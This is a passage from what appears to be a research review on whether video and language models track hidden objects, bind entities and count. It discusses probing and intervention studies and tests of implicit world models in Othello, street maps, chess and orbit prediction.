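The same training raised the middle-sized model's accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, about 33 more correct pairs out of 360. The model seems to have improved because it had acquired permanence. To check, the researchers trained other copies on similar scenes but never hid the inside of an opened box. In one version the objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random position in every frame, so only the background persisted. The last two columns show how often the predictor's guess matched a ball.

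| Extra training | IntPhys accuracy (%) | Moving ball after 1.07 s (%) | Ball in a closed box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 3 | 0–17 |
| Scenes with containers | 93.3 | – | 100 |
| Objects move normally | 94.3 | 88 | 0–30 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8 | 18 | 0–30 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7 | 58 | 0–30 |

The model that predicts balls will stay in boxes scored no higher on IntPhys than models that do not. The model trained on motionless scenes scored almost as high as the one trained on moving objects, although it was far worse at keeping track of a moving ball. Even training in which no object persisted gave nearly half the gain, perhaps because it made the model familiar with simple computer-drawn scenes. The ranking of the last three models also depended on how the researchers combined prediction errors. A higher IntPhys score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model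 has gained object permanence.

In the last row, the predictor trained on objects that never persist still learned to keep a moving ball for about a second in most scenes. So in these simple scenes, the new test can't fully separate permanence from a tendency to fill gaps with balls.

Training with real hands produced an even larger mismatch with the benchmark. A predictor trained on clips in which the hand either held a coin or had never held one learned that a hand that once held a coin will reveal one. It predicted a coin even when someone had removed it before the hand closed, so it had learned a surface regularity that could be mistaken for object permanence. When the researchers also trained the encoder and added clips of coins being removed, the model got all three cases right on held-out clips, though only three of those clips included a removal. However, its IntPhys accuracy fell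 to about 30 per cent, well below chance.

Further training on ordinary video can also improve the predictor. After 16,000 more steps with V-JEPA's usual kind of mask, the smallest model kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still usually lost a stationary one. With added masks that began partway through the clip, it instead kept a stationary ball but usually treated a moving one as if it had stopped where it was last seen. A model trained to predict features can evidently keep hidden objects, but what it keeps depends on the details of its training.

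### Models that predict pixels or tokens

VideoMAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, did worse than V-JEPA 2. Its larger version reconstructed the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions did not reconstruct any of the balls.

Cosmos-Predict1 turns video into a sequence of tokens and predicts the next ones, much as a language model predicts words. Xie and Alanwar compared the probabilities it gave to a ball and to an empty space when a box opened. In the control scenes, the ball rolled out of the picture just as the box closed. When the box stayed still, the probability of the ball relative to the empty space was higher than in the control in 97 per cent of scenes after 1.07 seconds and 87 per cent after 2.13. When the box moved, the figures were 53 and 23 per cent. A model with no memory of the ball's location would score about 50 per cent.

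A weaker control would have given the opposite answer. When the moving box was compared with a box that had never contained a ball, Cosmos seemed to remember the ball in the moving box in at least 90 per cent of scenes. It had apparently come to expect a ball somewhere in the scene, without connecting it to the box.

Both V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos therefore fail when a container carries an object, which is when a representation attached to the object would help most. However, all the moving-ball and box results come from simple drawn scenes, and Xie and Alanwar did not test diffusion-based video generators or models with built-in memory.

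### Physical plausibility inside video generators

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, probes on video generators did better on older tests than on IntPhys 2. The researchers ran each generator backwards from a real test clip to noise and recorded the activations along the way. Probes on the best generator were 81 per cent accurate at judging whether clips from the older tests, IntPhys and InfLevel, were physically possible, compared with 71 per cent for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the generators' compressed input again did no better than chance, which suggests that the information arises inside the generators.

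Ghorbani (2026) cautions in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* that a better probe score on a diffusion model's activations may only mean that the information is easier to extract there, because the model computes an estimate of the finished result from those activations at every step. In models that generate human body movements, equally well-tuned probes on the estimate recovered almost everything the activations contained about balance and flight. In the video generator Wan 2.1, a linear probe missed information about plausibility in the compressed video, but that information became readable after one fixed nonlinear step, so the input may contain it in a less accessible form.

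Interventions are better evidence than probes, provided that something other than the probe measures the effect. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) trained a probe on VideoMAE that recognised impossible events with about 70 per cent accuracy. Adding the probe's own direction to the activations made the probe classify every clip as impossible, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. But the probe multiplies the activations by its weights, so adding a multiple of those weights must raise its score. Alam also reports that changes after layer 5 had no effect, but the probe reads layer 5, which later layers can't influence. The experiment generated no video and did not otherwise show that the model's behaviour had changed.

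Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, trained a small network to predict from a video generator's activations whether people would find a clip physically plausible. They then used the network to steer new videos towards higher predicted plausibility. On CogVideoX-5B, this raised the score on a physics test from 0.363 to 0.496. On Wan 2.1, choosing the best of four videos raised the score from 0.569 to 0.612, and steering gave no further gain. The network's predictions were only moderately accurate, and activations could carry information about general plausibility without representing any particular object.

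Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, looked more directly at individual objects. They probed three open video generators using simulated videos of rolling, colliding and flying balls. The probes could read a ball's speed and direction better from the 1 to 2 per cent of patches around it than from the whole frame. For two of the generators, the probes still worked fairly well when a soda can replaced the ball.

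The researchers then took starting noises that normally produced a ball rolling left and pushed the activations in the probe's "right" direction. This made more balls roll right than prompting did. Prompting worked in 30 per cent of attempts with Wan 2.1 and in 4 per cent or fewer with the other models. Pushing towards "left" never turned a ball right. This shows that the generators use an internal state related to a ball's motion. However, Kneifl and colleagues could not steer any other property, such as gravity, and the balls were visible.

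### Processes that stop when hidden

Researchers can test what video generators do with hidden objects by asking for a video in which an object goes out of view and then reappears. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) includes 225 tasks of this kind. For example, a model might have to show an air mattress with its valve open, turn off the light, and turn it back on, by which time the mattress should be flatter. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the videos and agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with one another.

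In videos generated by Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, a process such as a mattress deflating moved forward in 84.6 per cent of videos when it stayed in view and in 17.4 per cent when something hid it. The models can evidently draw such a process, but they rarely continue it while it is out of sight. Objects also changed while hidden, as when a rectangular sponge was round when it reappeared. Only about two-thirds of each model's videos kept the scene consistent.

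Generators that let the user control the camera did worse: the process advanced after the camera looked away in at most 3.4 per cent of videos. They tended to freeze the whole scene, which Ma and colleagues attribute partly to training on films of motionless places. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) found the same pattern in 9,600 videos from 23 models, in which things that came back into view resumed from the state they were in when the camera left them. Enlarging Wan from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered its score for the state of returning objects from 0.66 to 0.62.

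A frozen scene is compatible with a limited form of object permanence, because the mattress is still there when the light comes back on. But the generators don't update their representation of the mattress while it is hidden. Similarly, one version of V-JEPA 2 kept representing a moving ball it could no longer see, but as stationary.

### Three balls in, four balls out

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, tested whether generated objects keep their identity and number. They wrote 150 programs that draw short animated scenes. A video model receives the first half of a scene, together with a text prompt, and has to produce the second half. Ninety of the programs test permanence, in three groups:

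- **Passing behind something.** Objects go through a tunnel or behind a screen and must come out with the same colours, order and number.
- **Covered in place.** A screen passes in front of several objects, which must be unchanged when it moves away. This group draws on Wynn's experiments with infants.
- **Inside a container.** An object must stay with its container. In one scene, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places, so a model that remembers only positions will put the wrong object in each box.

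The other 60 programs test solidity, for example whether a ball stops at a hole too small for it.

Twenty people compared pairs of videos from 14 models without knowing which model had made them. Each judgment combined the match with the prompt, the naturalness of the motion and object permanence. The researchers converted 361 comparisons into ratings with an average of 1,500. The table shows seven of the models.

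| Rank | Model | What it does with the first half | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Wan 3.0 Prime | uses it as a reference for a new video | 1,724 | 1,629–1,865 |
| 1= | MiniMax H3 | uses it as a reference for a new video | 1,724 | 1,645–1,838 |
| 3 | PWM-WROP | continues it | 1,680 | 1,604–1,782 |
| 4 | Seedance 2.5 | uses it as a reference for a new video | 1,650 | 1,554–1,752 |
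| 7 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | edits it frame by frame | 1,493 | 1,404–1,573 |
| 9 | Grok Imagine | continues it | 1,457 | 1,363–1,555 |
| 14 | MAGI-1 24B | continues it | 1,248 | 1,137–1,316 |

The first- and third-place models are 44 points apart, which on this scale means the higher-rated one would win about 56 per cent of comparisons. The intervals of the top four overlap, so their order is uncertain. The ratings are also only relative, so even the top models may fail many of the tasks. Models that edit the first half are at a disadvantage, because their output covers the same stretch of time as the input and can't properly show what happens next.

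The researchers made PWM-WROP by training an open Nvidia model on 1.5 million clips. Its rating suggests that training can improve permanence in generated video, but the clips came from the same 150 programs as the test. So, like the V-JEPA 2 predictor trained on boxes, it may have learned these scenes better than permanence in general. The rankings for each group of tasks are less reliable because they are based on only about 5 to 14 comparisons per model.

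In individual failures, the models got the number or position of hidden objects wrong. In one scene, three coloured balls roll along parallel lanes into a tunnel. In Gemini Omni Flash's video, four balls came out, and they were no longer in the right lanes. In another scene, three cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and the turntable makes a half turn. Seedance 2.5 drew the rotation correctly but then lifted the cup that was now at the front and showed the ball there. It had kept the ball at the front of the picture instead of moving it with its cup.

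Zhang and colleagues treat the fourth ball as a failure of permanence, but their pool scene suggests another cause. Six balls stand in a rack and a seventh rolls towards them, all in plain view. Gemini Omni Flash drew at least 12 balls, and the extra ones were there from the first frames, before any collision. A generator that can't reproduce the number of visible balls may also produce an extra one after a tunnel, even if it otherwise retains information about the balls that went in. Repeating the tunnel scene with a transparent tunnel would separate the two explanations.

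## Do language models keep track of things described only in words?

If a character in a story puts a key in a box and then puts the box in a car, a text-only language model can work out that the key is in the car only by combining the two facts. Text therefore tests binding and permanence without visual cues. It is a weaker test of individuation, because the writer has already divided the scene into objects by naming them.

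Text also differs from a test with a screen because the sentences stay in the model's input, so the model can go back to them when the question arrives. An infant can't look behind the screen. A model's correct answer could therefore come from an internal state that it updates as it reads the story, or from a search through the story at the end.

### Boxes with changing contents

Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced the standard test of this kind of tracking in 2023. It describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists up to 12 changes to them. Suppose Box 0 holds an apple, Box 1 a peach and Box 2 a jar. Someone puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple to Box 1. When asked about Box 1, the model has to answer that it contains the peach, the watch and the apple.

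A model can answer some of these questions by copying from the opening description, because no change affects the box in question. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore separates these cases from the rest. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) report Kim and Schuster's finding that models trained only on text failed, even with 175 billion parameters, and that the first to succeed was GPT-3.5, which was also trained on computer code.

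Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the boxes test was too much like running a program. They wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between containers, then asked where one object had ended up. In one version, people and models chose between two continuations. The 43 people in this part of the analysis were right 79.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 89 per cent on the simplest stories to 76 per cent on the hardest they saw. The accuracy of Pythia models rose from 53.5 per cent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 per cent at 12 billion, and matched that of people at 410 million. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters each, made almost no mistakes.

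A model might answer such questions from word associations, since keys are often in boxes. The researchers therefore replaced the objects with invented words such as "kel", or with unlikely contents such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its original level.

This rules out word association, but in Drożdż and Heilbron's example stories, a model could still answer correctly by picking the last container named as the object's location. The boxes test is harder to pass this way, because it asks what a box contains and the answer may depend on several sentences. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people had at most 40 seconds to read each story, while a model can consult every word as it answers.

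### Gathering the answer at the end

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether models update what each box contains as they read. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word before the answer. Probes trained to identify which box each object was in were right less than 30 per cent of the time for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. Probes trained to identify only whether each object was in the box named in the question were right almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model seems to collect information about one box once the question names it, instead of keeping track of all seven.

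When the text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model tags the word "jar", which makes the model less likely to name a jar, whichever box the question is about. This causes no errors in the original test, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues wrote new cases where the tag should cause errors, and measured how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Case | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B left it out | Llama-3.1-70B left it out |
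|---|---|---|---|
| Hat in Box 3; the text removes "the hat" from Box 0 | hat still in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Pills in Boxes 0 and 3; the text removes the one in Box 0 | pill still in Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | peach in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first case is ambiguous, because a reader might think the writer had named the wrong box. The two pills are a clearer test of whether a model represents each object separately. A model that did would keep the second pill, but the tag is attached to the word "pill" and not to a particular pill.

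Erasing the tag at the object's word in the two-pill case restored the missing pill about three-quarters of the time in both models. A probe could also read the removal from the box number, but erasing that information there had no effect. The larger model makes fewer of these errors, so it probably has other ways of handling removal.

Some evidence suggests that models carry a state forward. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave the open model Gemma-4-26B a list of swaps between objects, then replaced its activations for the last swap with those from a different list. The model's answers about the objects' locations shifted towards the other list in 28 to 59 per cent of questions, compared with 13 to 39 per cent for a sham edit. It still reported the first swap, the one that differed between the lists, correctly every time.

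This state is fragile, and Gemma began to fail after three swaps when it answered immediately. Dai and Fan also tested 13 models that can answer with or without written reasoning. With reasoning, 12 of them could follow more swaps, typically 4.6 times as many. Written reasoning lets a model record each new arrangement in words, so it doesn't have to hold the arrangement in its activations.

### Labels that tie words together

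Before a model can follow changes, it has to record who has what. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds the same label, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. The activation for a country in the *k*th pair would then be

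activation = *f*(country) + *b*ₖ

Here *f*(country) depends only on the country and *b*ₖ only on the pair. The activation for a person has the same form. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

If this is right, an experimenter can swap the labels without changing the countries. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of many countries in the second pair and subtracted the average for countries in the first pair. The countries cancel out, leaving the difference between the labels, *b*₂ − *b*₁. They added this difference to the activation for France and subtracted it from the activation for Thailand, which should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the original answer.

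| What the researchers changed | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Swapped the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swapped the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swapped both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size, on both | 97% | 100% |

The fourth row is strong evidence that the model uses the labels to form pairs, because swapping both sets of labels restores the original pairs. If the swaps simply damaged the activations, swapping both sets would not restore the pairs. Labels taken from passages about coloured shapes also worked on passages about countries, with 71 per cent accuracy for three pairs, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. So the labels distinguish things regardless of what the things are, like the position labels that vision-language models use for objects in a picture. However, Feng and Steinhardt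 found one question-answering task in which the model used another method.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later found that the labels record order. A small set of directions in the model's activations encodes whether an entity-attribute pair came first, second, third and so on. Shifting the first entity's activation towards the fourth position made the model more likely to answer with the fourth attribute.

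Language models can look up items in a list by their order, but this works poorly in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves pie". They copied activations between prompts so that each possible lookup method would produce a different word. Order controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list, but explained only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle, where many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The models also used two other methods, which find "Ann" through the word "pie" or through a pointer to "Ann" itself. A simulation that combined all three methods matched the models' predicted probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

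Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used passages in which each person has more than one property, such as a city of birth and a city of residence. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations for the cities formed a grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. When the researchers moved a city's activation across the grid, the model favoured that city most strongly when the activation was in its original cell, and less as it moved away. Disturbing the activations along the grid lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect.

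A row of this grid groups several features of one thing, much as an object file does. But these passages describe fixed facts, and the boxes test suggests that language models are worse at updating facts than at storing them.

### How many pairs can a model hold?

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters lists of names, each paired with a task, and asked for one name's task. They measured how many pairs it took for a model's accuracy to drop below the midpoint between its score with a single pair and chance. This limit ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, the most they could test. The typical limit was 3 for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for newer ones.

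In a finer measurement of 11 smaller models from four families, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size multiplied its capacity by about 1.8. But in the broader test, the capacity of the Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, so a larger model does not necessarily have a higher capacity.

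These limits differ from the limit of three or four object files in that accuracy declines gradually. A model that keeps half its accuracy with 10 pairs would keep about 70 per cent of it with five pairs and 30 per cent with 20, assuming a curve of middling steepness from Ravulapalli and Chadha's range. This looks more like growing interference between similar labels than running out of slots.

### A board learned from lists of moves

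Li and colleagues' Othello model is the clearest case of a model that keeps a running state. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another disc of its own colour. A single move can therefore change many squares, and a disc can change colour several times during a game, but the move list records only where each disc was placed.

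Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the result in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven different language models on the game and found the board layout in all of them, with very similar internal features. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), even a transformer with a single layer and a single attention head represents the board, and the representation is stronger in deeper networks. The model first updates this representation and then uses it to compute the legal moves.

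The main objection is that the model may have learned a large number of local rules instead of how Othello works. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of how the model detects rule violations, cites a forum post titled "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics". One such rule might be that when a player moves to C4 while holding E4, and the opponent holds D4, D4 flips. Enough such rules would give the right colour for nearly every square without any general procedure for tracing lines.

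The objection is more about how the model calculates the board than whether it has one. When Li and colleagues edited single discs in the model's board, its predicted moves changed, so later layers do use the board, however the earlier ones produced it. Drożdż and Heilbron note that this works even for positions that no real game can reach, which memorised positions can't explain. If the model relies on local rules, it should make errors in unusual positions. Drożdż and Heilbron also mention that researchers saw performance decline near the end of games, where a model may fall back on simpler rules of thumb.

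Othello is weaker evidence that models track objects than that they track states. The discs never move, so a model needs to track only whether each of the 64 squares is empty, black or white, without following any object from place to place. Training on Othello also rewards keeping track of the current board, because every next move depends on all of it. Predicting ordinary text seldom requires knowing where everything is, which may be why CodeLlama works out what is in a box only after the question appears.

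### Counting text

Language models can also keep track of quantities that the text never states. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a document, a model has to predict whether the next word will fit on the line, even though it receives text as word fragments rather than characters. If lines are 40 characters wide and the current one has 36, adding a space and a six-letter word would bring it to 43, so the line has to break.

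Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text. The model adds up the lengths of the text fragments (tokens) to keep a running count of characters. It represents the count as a position along a curve in its activations. Each feature in a family is active over one stretch of the curve, much as a place cell in an animal's brain fires when the animal is in one part of a room. Attention heads then twist the curve to compare the count with the line's width.

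T-Tech's project page *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that open models have features with the same hill-shaped responses, similar to the number-tuned units in image classifiers. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) found largely the same geometry in a mechanism that models use to keep to a target length. A character count is closer to a measurement of length than to a count of separate things, but the model produces it itself and uses it.

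Models also count the items in short lists well. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models counted the items in lists of up to 20 with 78 per cent accuracy at 2 billion parameters and 100 per cent at 9 billion.

Language models fail abruptly when they count longer runs of identical items. Dai and Fan gave 205 models strings of one repeated symbol, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and measured the length up to which each model usually counted the symbols exactly. The median limit was 50 and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 with commas but only 19 when another symbol separated the letters, which would not happen if it had a counter that worked on items in general.

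The abrupt drop in accuracy shows that these models are not simply estimating. Accuracy typically fell from above 80 per cent to below 20 over a range one-tenth as wide as the limit. If a model estimated with errors proportional to the number, as in the approximate number system, accuracy would fall from 80 to 20 per cent over a range from about half the limit to more than two and a half times the limit. Some errors also look like slips in counting. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors beyond its limit.

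Written reasoning did not help with this task. In 77 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, the median change from turning it on was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as much text. Dai and Fan suggest that a note written partway through the string is useless because the items are identical and the model can't find its place again.

The count can still be partly read from a model's activations after its answers fail. In six open models, the estimate from a probe on early layers kept rising with the true number beyond the range the models could count, while the estimate from a probe on the last layer fell as the number rose. Editing the probe's count at the last position did not change the answer. Shifting it at every item in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the six models, and only within the range they could count. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation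 Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also attributes the failure to how models route the count to the output. In both pictures and text, models can hold more information about a count than their answers show.

### How far apart are the numbers?

A scale with proportional errors is often described as logarithmic, meaning that 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that language models compress written numbers in a similar way, with the gaps between successive numbers shrinking as the numbers grow. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In Llama-3-8B, logarithmic spacing explained up to 88 per cent of the variation in these distances, while linear spacing explained at most 32 per cent. Logarithmic spacing also fitted models from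 the Mistral and Qwen families better than linear spacing did.

Such a scale could come from text alone. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web pages and found that a number ten times as large appears about a sixth as often. Theories of efficient coding predict roughly logarithmic spacing for quantities distributed like this. Frequency alone doesn't explain the spacing, because nouns as common as the numbers showed no such gradient. But the contexts in which people write numbers could explain the rest, so logarithmic spacing doesn't require a sense of how many things there are.

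The spacing also predicts behaviour poorly. Cacioli asked the models which of two expressions was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio between the numbers, as people's does, rising from 75 per cent when they differed by a twentieth to 89 per cent when one was three times the other. Mistral's numbers were also logarithmically spaced, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference.

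Stronger vision-language models tend to have language components with more orderly number scales. In *NumerosityVLM* (2026), logarithmic spacing explained 95 per cent of the variation for the numbers 1 to 100 in the stronger group and 43 per cent in the weaker group. But Cacioli's interventions suggest that models may not use the most orderly scales. Pushing Llama's activations towards larger numbers in an early layer changed its comparisons by only 2.8 percentage points, though this was about four times the effect of a random push. In the later layer where the spacing was most logarithmic, pushing towards larger numbers had barely more effect than a random push.

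## What do success and failure on these tests show about a world model?

A student can pass an exam without knowing the subject by cheating, or fail it despite knowing the subject well by panicking. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses these cases to distinguish competence, the ability a system has, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied this distinction from cognitive science to machines and argued that a fair comparison has to allow for the constraints each system works under. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* argues that researchers look for ways a language model could have succeeded without an ability, but rarely for reasons it could have failed despite having it.

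### Success without the ability

A model can pass some of these tests by using cues that untrained networks also pick up, by relying on familiar wording, or by recalling pictures from its training data. Researchers can rule out memorised test images by drawing new ones, so Gemini 3.7 Flash's exact answers about computer-drawn dots are better evidence than its answers about public photographs.

A probe's success can mislead in the same way. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct the changing state of the world in simple stories. The decoder was 98.1 per cent accurate when given the activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, but 98.5 per cent accurate when given only the input codes for the words of each sentence, before the language model had processed them. The decoder could work out the state from the events by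 itself, so its accuracy was no evidence that the language model had done so.

### Failure despite the ability

A model may fail a test because of how it has to answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model that can't respond in the format a test requires but assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. People also often get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

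On a part of the IntPhys video test whose answers are private, Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA did at least as well as people, and that both did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen. Adults know that hidden objects still exist, so errors on these events don't by themselves show that a model lacks this knowledge.

However, this argument could excuse any failure. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, cites a stricter definition. Under that definition, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under suitable conditions when it "tries". To apply it, an experimenter has to name the obstacle, remove it and check whether the model now succeeds. Some experiments described in earlier sections did roughly this.

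| Suspected obstacle | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patches don't line up with objects | Each Go stone filled exactly one patch | Accuracy still fell to zero from 50 stones |
| Wording of the prompt | Stable Diffusion 3.5 received large numbers in several wordings | At most 6.9% of pictures had the right number |
| Having to answer at once | GPT-5 mini could write hidden reasoning | Its counting range for dots rose from 2 to 7 |
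| No step-by-step looking | Qwen2.5-VL learned to point at each object | It counted well up to 15, where the version that answered directly scored zero |
| Test unlike the training | V-JEPA 2 saw only a small part of the picture, as in training | One of three versions kept track of a hidden moving ball for about a second |

Patch size and wording therefore can't explain those failures. GPT-5 mini did have an ability that didn't show when it answered immediately. The pointing result is harder to interpret, because the extra training may have created the ability instead of revealing it. Removing an obstacle also shows little about a model's ability if the change supplies the answer, as the prepared grids of objects did for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

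### Good directions from a bad map

A model may succeed reliably on a test without having a consistent picture of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea precise for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. Researchers usually test a model of such a world by checking whether its top prediction for the next step is legal.

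Suppose a town has eight crossroads in two rows of four, one row directly north of the other, and a street joins each crossroads to its neighbours. A model that always suggested "south" from the north row and "north" from the south row would never suggest an illegal turn. It would get full marks on the usual test, which checks whether suggested turns are legal, even though it would keep track only of the row and so have almost no map of the town.

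Vafa and colleagues proposed two better tests:

- **Compression.** Routes that end in the same place should have the same legal continuations. From A, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to F, where a driver can go north, east or west. If the model allows "west" after one route but not after the other, it fails on that pair of routes.
- **Distinction.** Routes that end in different places should have different continuations. B and C allow the same next turns (east, west and south), so looking one turn ahead can't separate them. Looking two turns ahead can, because "east, east" is legal from B but leaves the map from C, and "west, west" is legal from C but not from B. Recall is the share of real differences like these that the model's predictions reflect. Precision is the share of the differences in its predictions that are real.

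The researchers then trained networks like those used in language models on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes between two points, and another learned from random walks. A score of 1 is perfect in every column.

| Training routes | Most likely next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
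|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Both networks score very well on the two usual measures, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a much more accurate map, so the error rate alone doesn't explain the flaws in the network's map.

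The weakness mattered when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of each network's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent with 1 per cent of turns replaced, and to 6 per cent with 10 per cent replaced. The random-walk network still completed every route with 10 per cent replaced.

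The low scores of the shortest-route network may partly reflect its training. The tests counted a turn as allowed only if the network gave it a probability above 1 per cent, and a network trained only on efficient routes can be expected to give a legal but pointless turn less than that. This objection doesn't apply to the network trained on random walks, which still failed the compression test half the time.

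The same tests also apply to number. Seven dots in a row and seven in a heap are the same state for counting, so a model that represents number should treat them alike. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 5 fails the compression test when it counts repeated letters, because its counting limit depends on the symbol that separates them.

### Chess moves and planetary orbits

Later work found the same gap in other settings. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models on lists of chess moves. Those trained on the most games chose a legal move 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time. At the higher rate, a model would make 75 moves without an illegal one in about 98.5 per cent of games.

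The researchers then had each model play an opponent that made only legal moves, but always picked the one after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, this opponent forced an illegal move in about 39 per cent of games that began with openings from the training data. The rate rose to 67 per cent when games began with 20 random legal moves, and to 86 per cent with 60. The model had apparently learned the positions that people reach better than it had learned the rules.

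Probes could read the board from these models, but the models seemed to make little use of it. Another opponent, which chose moves that would make the probe's board as wrong as possible, was much less effective at provoking illegal moves. In the models trained on the most games, at least 80 per cent of the illegal moves this opponent provoked were also illegal on the board the probe read, so the models had the correct information but did not use it, as with some of the counts in vision-language models. This seems to conflict with the Othello experiments, in which editing the board changed the predicted moves. One possible reason is that Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, and a model may already have finished using its board by then.

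In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a model carries over to a new task. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which depends on the masses of the planet and its star and the distance between them. If the network had been using gravity to predict orbits, the new task should have been easy.

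The model's force predictions were poor. A program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five left out distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

The researchers also trained Othello models further to draw the whole board. Even when the drawn board was wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the real one. The models had recovered enough of the board to do the task they were originally trained on. These results don't prove that the models lacked the rest, because a network can hold information that a little further training fails to bring out. But they show that the original training made some parts of the world much easier to use than others.

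### Three views of what a world model is

How much these failures matter depends on what a world model is supposed to be. One view is that it is a coherent simulation. *WoW* (2025), a project on models for robots, defines it as a learned representation of how an environment changes, which can simulate future states. It also claims that training a model to reduce prediction error forces it to learn physical laws and object permanence. V-JEPA 2 is a counterexample to that claim, since it learned by prediction but usually lost track of hidden moving balls.

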